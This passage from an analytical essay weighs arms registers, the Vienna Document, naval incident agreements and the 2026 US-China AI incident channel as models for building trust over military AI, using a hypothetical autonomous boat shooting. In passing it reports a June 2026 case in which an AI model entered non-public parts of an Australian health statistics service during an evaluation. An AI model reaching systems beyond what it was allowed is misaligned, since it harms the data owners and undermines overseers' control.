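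The major powers also disagree about what the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forms should cover. Members last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly. At talks in August 2026, Russia pressed for consideration of its proposal to add military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia has accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine deny, and the new entry would give Russia another place to press the charge. The group works by consensus, and CBW Events names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the direction of the talks. A form for military AI would be nearly useless if it went fifteen years without a real revision, since one written in 2011, for example, would not have covered language models.

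The UN Register of Conventional Arms, created in 1991, is a voluntary record of states' imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapon, including tanks, warships and combat aircraft. More than 120 states reported in the peak years of the early 2000s, but fewer than half as many did by the late 2010s. Part of the decline came from states that had nothing to declare and stopped sending a form to confirm it. The United States and Russia reported from the start. China withdrew in the late 1990s because American reports listed arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. It did not dispute that the sales took place, and it returned in 2007.

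Both the buyer and the seller of tanks are asked to report the sale to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, so if only one does, anyone can see the discrepancy. The returns that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention lack this check. It would also be missing when a military trains an AI model on its own computers, because no second party is involved that could report it.

UN reporting on military spending, which began in the early 1980s, has also declined, from about 80 states in the early 2000s to far fewer by the late 2010s. China began to take part in 2007, but outside estimates put its real spending well above its official budget. Russia classifies a large part of its defence budget. Readers can at least check a spending report against published budgets and the number of ships and aircraft a country fields. They would have much less evidence to check a ministry's statement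 that it had tested its targeting software.

### What states share on military AI

Most of what governments share openly is published policy. The United States has released its directive and ethical principles, and Britain published a defence AI policy in 2022. China has issued position papers on military AI, but they address what all states should do and contain little about the rules its own forces follow. Russia has set out its views in papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

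Allies share much more with each other. In 2020 the Pentagon brought together officials from 13 countries in an AI Partnership for Defense to discuss policy and practice. In a trial in Britain in April 2023, American, British and Australian forces exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones using them were in flight. Sharing the most sensitive kind of information is therefore technically possible. But these three countries already share intelligence and expect to fight on the same side, so if one finds a weakness in another's model, all three have reason to fix it.

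Nothing comparable exists between the United States and China, although in November 2026 they came closer to an exchange on testing. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also mentioned practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The word "release" suggests commercial models rather than weapons, and Bessent did not mention the armed forces in that part of his remarks. He described the exchange as something he expected, not as a settled agreement between the governments.

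The plan could still have some military value, because armed forces use general-purpose models for planning and intelligence. A good test of whether such a model invents facts would be as useful to them as to a bank, but it would not help a navy check whether a boat's AI system can recognise a fishing vessel near a reef.

China has said less in public. After talks in New York in September, Xinhua said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). AsiaOne reported that Bessent's televised account of the Shenzhen summit covered human involvement in military decisions but no exchange of data. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding on human involvement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

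Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the US-China AI dialogue in July as a way to see where China was going with AI and where it was failing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She no longer speaks for the government, and she was trying to persuade an American audience that the talks were worth having. But a Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to share only information that was already public.

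### Whether partial reporting is worth having

Supporters of voluntary returns argue that even incomplete ones build a habit of reporting and expose gaps. The biological returns offer some support for the claim about habit. The support unit's head called the first return the hardest, and nine countries sent their first in 2025, compared with one in 2020. But many states that had formed a habit of reporting to the arms Register later stopped. States seem to need training and reminders to keep reporting, and no institution provides these for military AI.

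Filling in a form on military AI often exposes gaps in what a government knows about its own systems. An official may discover that the ministry has no list of the systems it uses, or that nobody has the authority to compile one. That would be worth finding out even if no foreign government ever read the form. It would do less to reassure a rival, which cannot tell whether the government lacks the missing information or is withholding it.

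Partial reporting between rivals would work best on events that both can see. If the two navies at the shoal each filed a short report on every close encounter between their boats, giving the time, position and movements, each could compare the other's version with its own, much as the Register allows with arms sales. A navy that left out an encounter would know that the other had probably recorded it. The reports would show each navy whether the other tells the truth about events they can both check, which is some guide to whether it tells the truth about its software. They would not explain why a boat had turned or fired.

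## Joint exercises, observers and tabletop games

A rival needs to trust a government less when it can watch military activity itself than when it has only a written report. The government can announce its exercises and invite foreign officers to observe them, so that they can see the manoeuvres are not cover for an attack. It can also train alongside the rival, which shows each side how the other's crews behave and lets their officers meet. Or officials from both countries can play through an imaginary crisis in a tabletop game, which shows each side how the other interprets events and what it might do next.

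### The Vienna Document and its thresholds

The Vienna Document is the most developed system for observing military exercises. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted the current version in 2011 as a politically binding agreement. A state must notify the others before an exercise with at least 9,000 troops and let them observe one with at least 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). The notice period is six weeks. The rules cover Europe and Central Asia, but in Russia they apply only west of the Urals.

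Under the Vienna Document, states exchange data on their forces every year and accept inspections. From 1992 to 2012 they carried out about 90 inspections a year, along with 45 visits to check the data. The visits continued for a time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By that October, foreign inspectors had made 19 visits to Ukraine and five to Russia, though they could not enter the parts of Ukraine that its government no longer controlled. In April 2015 Russia used its rights under the Document to send inspectors to Joint Warrior, a NATO exercise off Scotland.

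When the threshold is fixed, a government also knows how large an exercise it can hold without observers. The figures below come from NATO (2017), which treats Russia's central and eastern military districts as outside the Document's zone.

| Exercise | District | Troops Russia announced | Troops estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | Southern | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | Western | 11,900 | 13,000 |
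| Vostok 2010 | Eastern | 20,000 | None given |
| Tsentr 2011 | Central | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Kavkaz 2012 | Southern | 8,000 | None given |
| Zapad 2013 | Western | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | Eastern | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Central | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Southern | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Western | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

Russia's announced troop numbers are suspicious even without NATO's estimates, which are rough and come from a party to the dispute. Russia announced fewer than 13,000 troops for every exercise in its western and southern districts, so it never had to invite observers. In the central and eastern districts, where nobody had a right to observe, it announced as many as 100,000. NATO says this is because Russia split its western and southern exercises into parts small enough to escape the rules.

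Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad 2017, with 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. That was 300 short of the threshold. Several Western leaders had predicted 100,000 troops or more, but The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* later put the actual total at about 48,000. NATO thought that about 12,000 had exercised in Belarus, so nearly all the unannounced troops were in Russia.

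Belarus invited about 90 foreign officials anyway. One of them, Alex Tiersky, described the visit in the Helsinki Commission's *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017). Belarusian officers briefed the guests one day and took them to a live-fire demonstration the next, with tanks, rocket launchers, aircraft and drones. Tiersky found the demonstration impressive but had little chance to judge the size of the whole exercise. If NATO's estimate is right, most of the troops were outside Belarus.

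Secrecy also led outsiders to believe things that were probably false. Keir Giles, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, mentions a German newspaper report that Zapad had rehearsed an all-out invasion of northern Europe, a claim that did not fit the movements analysts observed. Russia may not have minded, since according to NATO it later pointed to the highest estimates as proof that Western fears were exaggerated.

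Governments can also avoid giving six weeks' notice by holding a snap drill, which a commander orders without warning the troops. The exemption is sensible, because an army that knows the date in advance cannot test its readiness. The state must still notify the others when the drill begins and invite observers if it lasts more than 72 hours. Russia's chief of general staff reported that his forces had held 24 large snap drills by November 2017, some reportedly with about 150,000 troops. NATO says Russia used one to hide troop movements at the start of the Ukraine crisis.

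### Russia's refusal to explain itself

Under the Vienna Document, a state worried about another state's unusual, unannounced military activity can demand an explanation within 48 hours, then call a meeting with that state, and then call one with all OSCE states. Ukraine used this procedure on 7 April 2021, when it believed that Russia had massed 110,000 troops near its border and in Crimea. Ukraine's delegation to the OSCE (2021) reported that 39 states attended the consultations three days later, without Russia. The UK government's *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3* quotes Russia's position that it "sees no reason for the implementation of procedures". A Russian delegate attended the wider meeting on 14 April. Russia then announced it was withdrawing some of the troops, but Ukraine complained that many of their weapons would stay.

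Early the next year Russia refused a Latvian inspection near Smolensk and Bryansk, citing the pandemic, although Russian officers had inspected Latvian forces only weeks before. On 10 February 2022 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus about a large exercise it was holding with Russia. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the threshold. Ukraine questioned Russia the next day. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* quotes the reply of 14 February, in which Russia denied any "significant military activity" that would require notice and said it would not attend the meetings. Embassy Life carried a Russian accusation that Ukraine was trying to divert attention from its own forces near Donbas. Also on 14 February, the defence ministers of Ukraine and Belarus agreed to visit each other's exercises. Ten days later Russia invaded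 Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

The procedure could not make Russia explain itself, but it put the refusal on record. Such a refusal was not reliable evidence of an imminent invasion. Russia gave much the same answer in April 2021 and did not invade that spring, but it did invade after the second refusal.

Russia temporarily stopped carrying out the Document in January 2022 and left it for good that March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. By early 2023 it had also refused to supply its yearly data, the Arms Control Association reported. Western governments have contributed to the breakdown since the invasion. The European Leadership Network (2025) notes that their policy of "no business as usual" rules out inspections in Russia and Belarus, and that the OSCE's security bodies are paralysed because they need consensus.

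Most other members still carry out inspections and visits, some under bilateral arrangements, although Armenia and Azerbaijan take only a limited part. The system therefore survives mainly among states that have less reason to fear one another. It is unlikely to be updated soon. Russia rejected a 2019 proposal from Germany and 33 co-sponsors. In December 2026, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in a future arms control mechanism (Sputnik, *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*, 2026).

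### China at RIMPAC

China does not belong to the OSCE and has no comparable agreement with the United States on observing exercises. For a few years, though, the two navies trained together at RIMPAC, a large naval exercise that the United States hosts around Hawaii every two years. China sent four ships in 2014 and five in 2016. Its crews practised gunnery, rescue and medical work with the others, but a 1999 American law prevented the Pentagon from showing Chinese forces advanced combat operations. In 2014 China also sent an uninvited spy ship to listen from international waters, evidently expecting to learn things it would not see as a guest.

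In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to that summer's RIMPAC naval exercise because China had placed missiles and other military equipment on disputed islands in the South China Sea. Congress then barred China from returning unless it removed the weapons and met other conditions. Nobody had accused the Chinese crews of misbehaving at RIMPAC. Participation had become a reward for good relations, so it ended when relations worsened and contact between the navies might have helped most.

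The American decision was still defensible. Continuing to invite China might have suggested that the missiles did not matter, and joint training can teach a rival useful skills. A hotline, by contrast, need not be treated as a favour by either government, and cutting it off hurts both. It is unclear how much the two RIMPACs achieved. Few of the officers who meet in Hawaii will later face each other in the South China Sea, and captains there follow orders from governments whose dispute joint training does not address.

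### What an observer could learn about a machine

An officer watching an exercise with self-steering tanks can count them but cannot see how much of their behavior the software controls. The navy whose boat fired at the shoal might invite its rival to a demonstration in which a boat approaches an unknown vessel, slows down and turns away. The rival's observers would see the same thing whether the boat's software selected that response, an operator ashore took over, or the boat followed a script.

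The host also chooses the settings. It could require an operator to approve every shot while the visitors are there, then let the boats fire on their own a week later. Commanders might also change the settings in a crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND Corporation game about a future conflict in East Asia, in which players gave their systems more or less autonomy to signal resolve. The settings an observer sees in peacetime may therefore be a poor guide to those used in a crisis, even if the host is honest.

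Observers are also unlikely to see rare faults. If a boat wrongly opens fire in one encounter out of 200, observers who watch ten encounters have a 5 percent chance of seeing it. They would need to watch about 600 to have a 95 percent chance. A visitor could improve the odds by bringing its own boat and choosing how to approach, but the host would then be showing a rival how to provoke its boats into firing.

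Troop thresholds would not work well either. Three hundred operators might control 2,000 uncrewed craft, but their exercise would fall far below the Vienna Document's notification threshold of 9,000 troops. States could count the craft instead, but they would have to decide whether a small reconnaissance drone counts as much as an armed boat. If the threshold were 500 craft, a state could also avoid giving notice by using 499.

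Observers could still learn something useful without knowing what the software does. If a navy announced that 40 armed boats would exercise near the shoal for three days, its rival would have less reason to mistake their arrival for an attack, and could check the number, place and dates.

### AI exercises so far

Allies have gone furthest with joint exercises. Some months after their 2023 drone trial in Britain, American, British and Australian forces tested robotic ground vehicles in South Australia while jamming the vehicles' signals and attacking their sensors with lasers. Jamming also cut the patrol boats at the shoal off from their operators, so the results would interest any navy. But the three governments announced the purpose of the trial without publishing how often the vehicles failed, so rivals learned that they were working on the problem but not whether they had solved it.

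The states that endorsed the Political Declaration have mostly held discussions. When they met near Washington in March 2024, they set up working groups on assurance, accountability and human oversight. They do not appear to have published findings from any joint exercise, and an exercise among them would not include Russia or China, which have not endorsed the declaration.

American and Chinese experts have met more regularly, through a Track II dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discussed the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva*, which also covered both countries' concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats.

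AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals that two other participants published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wanted only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems and protecting energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the same words for different amounts of autonomy.

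Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. The two papers make policy proposals and do not report the results of a crisis game, though they contain material that could be used in one. In one of Jiang's scenarios, a country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on its network, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

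### Proposals to add AI to the Vienna Document

OSCE states formally discussed military AI between 2019 and 2021, including whether to update the Vienna Document to cover it. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, but it appeared after those talks had lapsed. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, accepts that states are unlikely to amend the Document soon because the war in Ukraine has destroyed trust, and suggests instead that they voluntarily apply parts of it to AI and that states elsewhere follow their example.

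Miotto argues that if a country sends a self-navigating drone along its border, its neighbour may care more about why the drone is there than about how well its software works. The proposal therefore does not cover software. OSCE states could instead add AI to what they already tell each other about military budgets, research, doctrine and planned equipment, and discuss it at the OSCE's seminars on military doctrine. They could also demonstrate new weapons that use AI, as the Document already requires for new types of major weapon. An army might show how an armoured vehicle plans its route without revealing the model or the training data. Miotto leaves out observing exercises because states would probably find it too intrusive.

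The best evidence for this approach comes from cyberspace. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE states adopted sixteen voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanges of information about doctrine and strategy. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia must have accepted the later measures after it annexed Crimea. According to research Miotto cites, even unfriendly states are likely to exchange doctrines, but only like-minded states are open to observing one another's cyber exercises. However, adopting a measure is easier than carrying it out, and when a government publishes its doctrine, rivals learn mostly what it is willing to reveal.

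Demonstrations can make a neighbour more worried, because an army that shows off a vehicle's navigation also shows what the vehicle can do. The existing rule applies when a state introduces a new type of weapon, but a software update can change how an old tank behaves without making it a new type. The Document's equipment categories also exclude warships, so they would not cover the patrol boats at the shoal. China and the United States would need a separate agreement to cover them.

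### The case for games

A tabletop game avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to bring a weapon. In a game based on the shoal, the organisers might tell one team only that its boat is burning, and tell the other that its own boat fired by mistake, but not why. The second team would have to decide how much to disclose in order to be believed, and the first would have to decide whether to believe it. If the teams then swapped roles, each navy would see what kind of explanation the other found convincing, without revealing how its own boats recognise a target.

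A shot would take seconds, but people would decide whether to retaliate. The two governments would learn little about that decision from an exercise at sea. A tabletop game might let them examine it, and might also expose a misunderstanding before it did any harm. For example, one side might assume that destroying an uncrewed boat is a minor matter because nobody dies, while the other treats it like an attack on any other warship.

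Games can also reveal outcomes that planners did not expect. In RAND's game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but a single game in which players and organisers decided how imaginary machines would behave cannot show how often real systems would escalate.

The claim that games expose little is also only partly true. A team that accepts the loss of three boats before responding has shown its rival something about its limits. A careful government would expect this and might tell its players to appear tougher than it is, for the same reason that states in Fearon's account exaggerate their strength. Track II players have less reason to pretend, but they may also be wrong about what their governments would do. A retired admiral and a professor can agree within an hour that the shooting was an accident,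 but their defence ministries might not, especially if the officials deciding had never taken part in a game.

Rivals could reduce these problems by setting games on an invented coast with invented countries, and by having serving officials play privately alongside the outside experts. The officials would learn which questions the other side asks first and which evidence it requests, even if neither government published anything about the game. Such games are also cheap enough to continue when relations are poor, provided that neither government treats an invitation as a reward, as happened with RIMPAC.

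## Incident notification and crisis hotlines

Once a machine has fired, exercises and observers are of little use, and the two governments have to talk. For an alert to work, one side must detect the event, judge it serious, get permission from superiors and send a message, and the other side must receive the message, believe it and act on it. If each of these seven steps had a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, fewer than half of all alerts would succeed. The American and Soviet navies did well partly because they agreed on rules that reduced the number of incidents they had to explain.

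### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other by cutting across each other's bows, aiming guns at each other and shining searchlights at the bridge. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet destroyers in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the American carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea and then crashed, killing everyone on the plane. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. On 25 May 1972 the US navy secretary, John Warner, and the commander of the Soviet navy, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

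Most of its rules concern actions the other crew can see. Ships must keep well clear of each other. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, launch objects towards it or light up its bridge. Pilots may not stage mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side also gives three to five days' notice of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two navies discussed fixed minimum distances but did not agree on any, so captains must judge what "well clear" means.

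Unlike most measures for military AI, the agreement is legally binding, although it has no inspectors, court or penalties. It renews automatically every three years, and either side can leave on six months' notice.

Complaints went through the naval attachés at each embassy, and American and Soviet naval officers met once a year to review them. An American admiral who thought a Soviet captain had come too close could raise it with a Soviet admiral, who understood ship handling and could have the captain's orders changed. The meetings attracted little publicity, so an officer could concede a mistake without embarrassing his government. They continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, when the United States cut most other military contacts.

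Good figures on the agreement's results are scarce. A common estimate puts the number of serious incidents in the late 1960s at more than 100 a year. In an early study of the agreement, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reported about 40 potentially dangerous incidents in the year to June 1983. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the thaw in relations during the 1970s probably contributed to the fall. But relations were bad again by 1983, and the number was still well below its earlier level.

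The agreement did not end all dangerous behaviour. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when roughly 150 American and Soviet naval vessels were in the Mediterranean, Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement covers only the high seas, so it could not settle whether the American ships had a right to be there.

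Both navies nevertheless had good reason to keep to the rules. Each had ships around the world and shadowed the other's, so each wanted the other's captains to be careful. The rules let them go on spying, and neither had to give up a ship or reveal what its weapons could do. If a ship swung a gun turret towards another, the other crew could see the breach without an inspector. A navy that broke the rules could also expect the same treatment for its own ships.

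### The American and Chinese record

The United States and China have made similar agreements with much worse results. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up regular meetings on safety at sea but contained no rules of behaviour. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. American officials struggled for hours to reach a senior Chinese officer by phone.

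The American and Chinese defence ministries opened a direct line in 2008. They added non-binding rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. These rules closely resemble the American-Soviet ones, calling for safe distances and no simulated attacks, but dangerous approaches continued. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur*. In October 2023 a Chinese fighter flew within 10 feet of a B-52 bomber at night.

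The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, it counted nearly 300. China blames American surveillance flights near its coast, and a Chinese research group has counted about 1,000 of them a year over the South China Sea. After Biden and Xi restored military contacts in November 2023, the Pentagon reported fewer risky intercepts. The rules had not changed, so Beijing had probably given its pilots different orders because it wanted better relations.

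China has less to gain from such rules than the Soviet Union had. American forces patrol near China far more often than Chinese forces patrol near the United States. Beijing objects to foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, while Washington insists international law allows it. Rules that make the patrols safer also make them easier to continue, and American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared such rules to seat belts for speeding drivers. Some risk of collision may suit Beijing if it keeps the Americans further away.

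Beijing has also refused to talk during disputes. In August 2022 it cancelled several military channels, including the meetings under the 1998 agreement, because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. Beijing treated a phone call as a reward for good relations, as Washington had treated the invitation to RIMPAC.

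Carla Freeman, an American specialist on Chinese foreign policy, attributes China's unanswered calls to its chain of command. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defence minister, whom the US defence secretary would normally call, does not command the troops. In the first hours of a crisis the leadership may not have settled its position, and an officer who speaks before it does takes a personal risk. If this is right, a faster or more secure line would not help much, because whoever answered would still lack permission to say anything useful.

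Chinese commanders do talk when they have had time to prepare. In October 2020, after American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that no attack was imminent. He gave Li the same assurance in January 2021. An alert that an autonomous weapon had already fired would leave commanders much less time to prepare.

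### The AI channel agreed in 2026

The AI channel began as an American proposal, which Bessent raised with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026. Sedensky described it as a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI and treated them as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

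Days later the presidents met in Washington, and both governments published short texts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text includes both but uses "AI" instead of "SI". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

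ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for alerts about "serious incidents" and a dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to EconoTimes, each government would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. China's public summary did not list the exchanges on testing and human judgment that Bessent expected.

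| Question | What the governments have made public | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | "Incidents" in the September texts, "serious incidents" in Bessent's speech | Whether a near miss, a stolen model or an accidental shooting counts |
| Who answers? | Nothing | Whether staff are on duty at night, and which leaders they can wake |
| How fast? | Bessent expects prompt warnings | Any deadline for a warning or a reply |
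| Does it cover armed forces? | Nothing explicit | Whether an armed drone belongs here or on the defence ministries' line |
| What must the recipient do? | Nothing | Whether it has to reply, share evidence or hold fire |

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date.

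Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen two days later, and either government could count that as the exchange. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, about safety risks and human control, and does not mention the dialogue or the channel. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). By early December neither government had publicly confirmed a separate round of talks.

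Military coverage is the most important gap for a case like the shoal. If trade and finance officials run the channel, they may know a great deal about commercial models but nothing about patrol boats. The defence ministries already have their own line, so the government whose boat fired could give two explanations. A finance official might report a malfunction while an admiral, defending his service, insisted that the boat had responded lawfully to a threat. The other government would probably believe whichever version it found more alarming.

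The vagueness may be temporary, because two months is a short time to set up a new line between rivals. The first American-Soviet hotline took longer. According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could hinder it.

### Where an alert can fail

Even if the channel covers weapons and the government whose boat fired at the shoal wants to use it, that government must first learn what happened. Jamming had cut the boat off from its operators, so they might hear about the shooting from the other side. A government may find it even harder to notice an incident inside a company. In June 2026, EconoTimes reports, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. A government can warn others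 about such an intrusion only if the company notices and reports it.

Officials then have to decide whether the event is serious enough to report. A low threshold would produce so many minor warnings that the staff might stop paying attention, while a high one would leave little to report that the other side had not already noticed. The two governments also worry about different things. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore expect a warning if an American model spread damaging stories about China's leaders, but Washington would hardly regard that as an incident.

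Embarrassment can keep a state from alerting another to an incident, even when nobody doubts that it was serious. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. The two armies had had a hotline for decades, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan and publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. A warning could hardly have arrived before the missile came down, because it spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, but India could have told Pakistan within the hour that no more missiles were coming.

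Sending a message is comparatively easy if the hotline still works. Washington and Moscow used written messages on theirs from the start, which let each side choose its words and translate the other's carefully. Software can now imitate a minister's voice, which is another reason to prefer encrypted text.

A message can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never got to its radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. He waited, and the rocket came down in the sea. An AI channel between finance ministries could fail in the same way if its staff did not know which naval command had boats at the shoal.

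Even officials who talk promptly may not agree on the facts. According to the Pentagon, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone. The two defence ministers spoke the next day, and the Pentagon released video from the drone, but Russia did not accept the American account. The incident did not escalate. It presumably helped that nobody had died and that each government knew the other was willing to talk.

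In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft headed towards the scene. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. Soviet forces in the area could watch the aircraft for themselves, so Moscow did not have to rely entirely on Johnson's word.

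### Speed and doubtful attribution

Leaders had time in 1967 to warn each other about aircraft, but the patrol boats' fight took only seconds. If other boats nearby had been set to join in automatically, several could have been on fire before any officer picked up a phone. A fight between machines that ends so quickly cannot be stopped by a hotline, so a call can only affect what people order next.

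Even sending an alert in time can be difficult. Suppose the owner needs 30 minutes to learn of the shooting, 45 to examine the data, an hour to get clearance and 15 minutes to translate and send the message. The alert goes out after two and a half hours. If the other government plans to choose its response within an hour, it will decide without the alert, even though nobody has made a mistake.

The governments could shorten the delay by agreeing on a first message in advance. A duty officer might have standing permission to report, within ten minutes, that an uncrewed boat had fired, that the cause was unknown and that all other boats had orders to hold fire. The governments could also agree that sending the message would not be an admission of fault. But leaders would have to let a junior officer speak for the state before they knew the facts. That is difficult for any government and, if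 Freeman's explanation is right, particularly for China. The officer's statement about the other boats would also be false if they were out of contact, unless their software already made them stop after a shot.

The caller may not be able to identify the cause for days. The boat's logs might have sunk with it or might need specialists to interpret them, and an intruder might have tampered with the software. If the caller gives a confident explanation in the first hour, he may have to withdraw it later, which would cast doubt on everything else he had reported.

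It may also be unclear which government should warn the other when an incident involves a commercial model. Suppose that criminals in a third country download a Chinese company's published model, run it on rented machines in Europe and use it to attack an American power company. Under Bessent's description, China should give the warning if the incident involves one of its models. But the company and the Chinese government might not know about the attack, and the Americans might find a Chinese model in their power grid and suspect the Chinese state. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both common criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

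### Why a rival may suspect a trick

A government planning to seize the shoal would have a strong reason to send a false warning. It could report that its boats had malfunctioned and might behave erratically, and ask the other navy not to shoot while engineers regained control. The boats could then take up positions without resistance.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an honest warning. Suppose that holding fire against a real attack would do the other navy 12 units of harm, and that firing on boats that had really malfunctioned would do it 3. It should hold fire only if it puts the chance of a trick below one in five. In quiet times it might put that chance at one in 50 and wait. In a crisis it might put it at one in four and shoot, so the same honest message fails when the danger of war is greatest.

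The sender can make the other navy more likely to hold fire by limiting the damage a trick could do. If it stopped the boats' engines and let them drift, the harm from wrongly holding fire might fall from 12 units to 3. The other navy should then hold fire if it thinks a trick is less likely than a malfunction. Stopping the boats is also a costly signal, much like ordering them back to port. However, the sender can stop them only if it still controls them or has fitted them with a device that stops them when they lose contact.

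Suspicion can also make a government reject an explanation that is partly true, because officials who hear one false statement in a crisis have little reason to check whether the rest is true. In 2023, China said that its balloon was a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon and dismissed the Chinese account. General Milley later said that it was a spy balloon, but that it had met winds too strong for its motor. China may therefore have lied about the balloon's purpose but told the truth about its route.

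### Rules for what the other side can see

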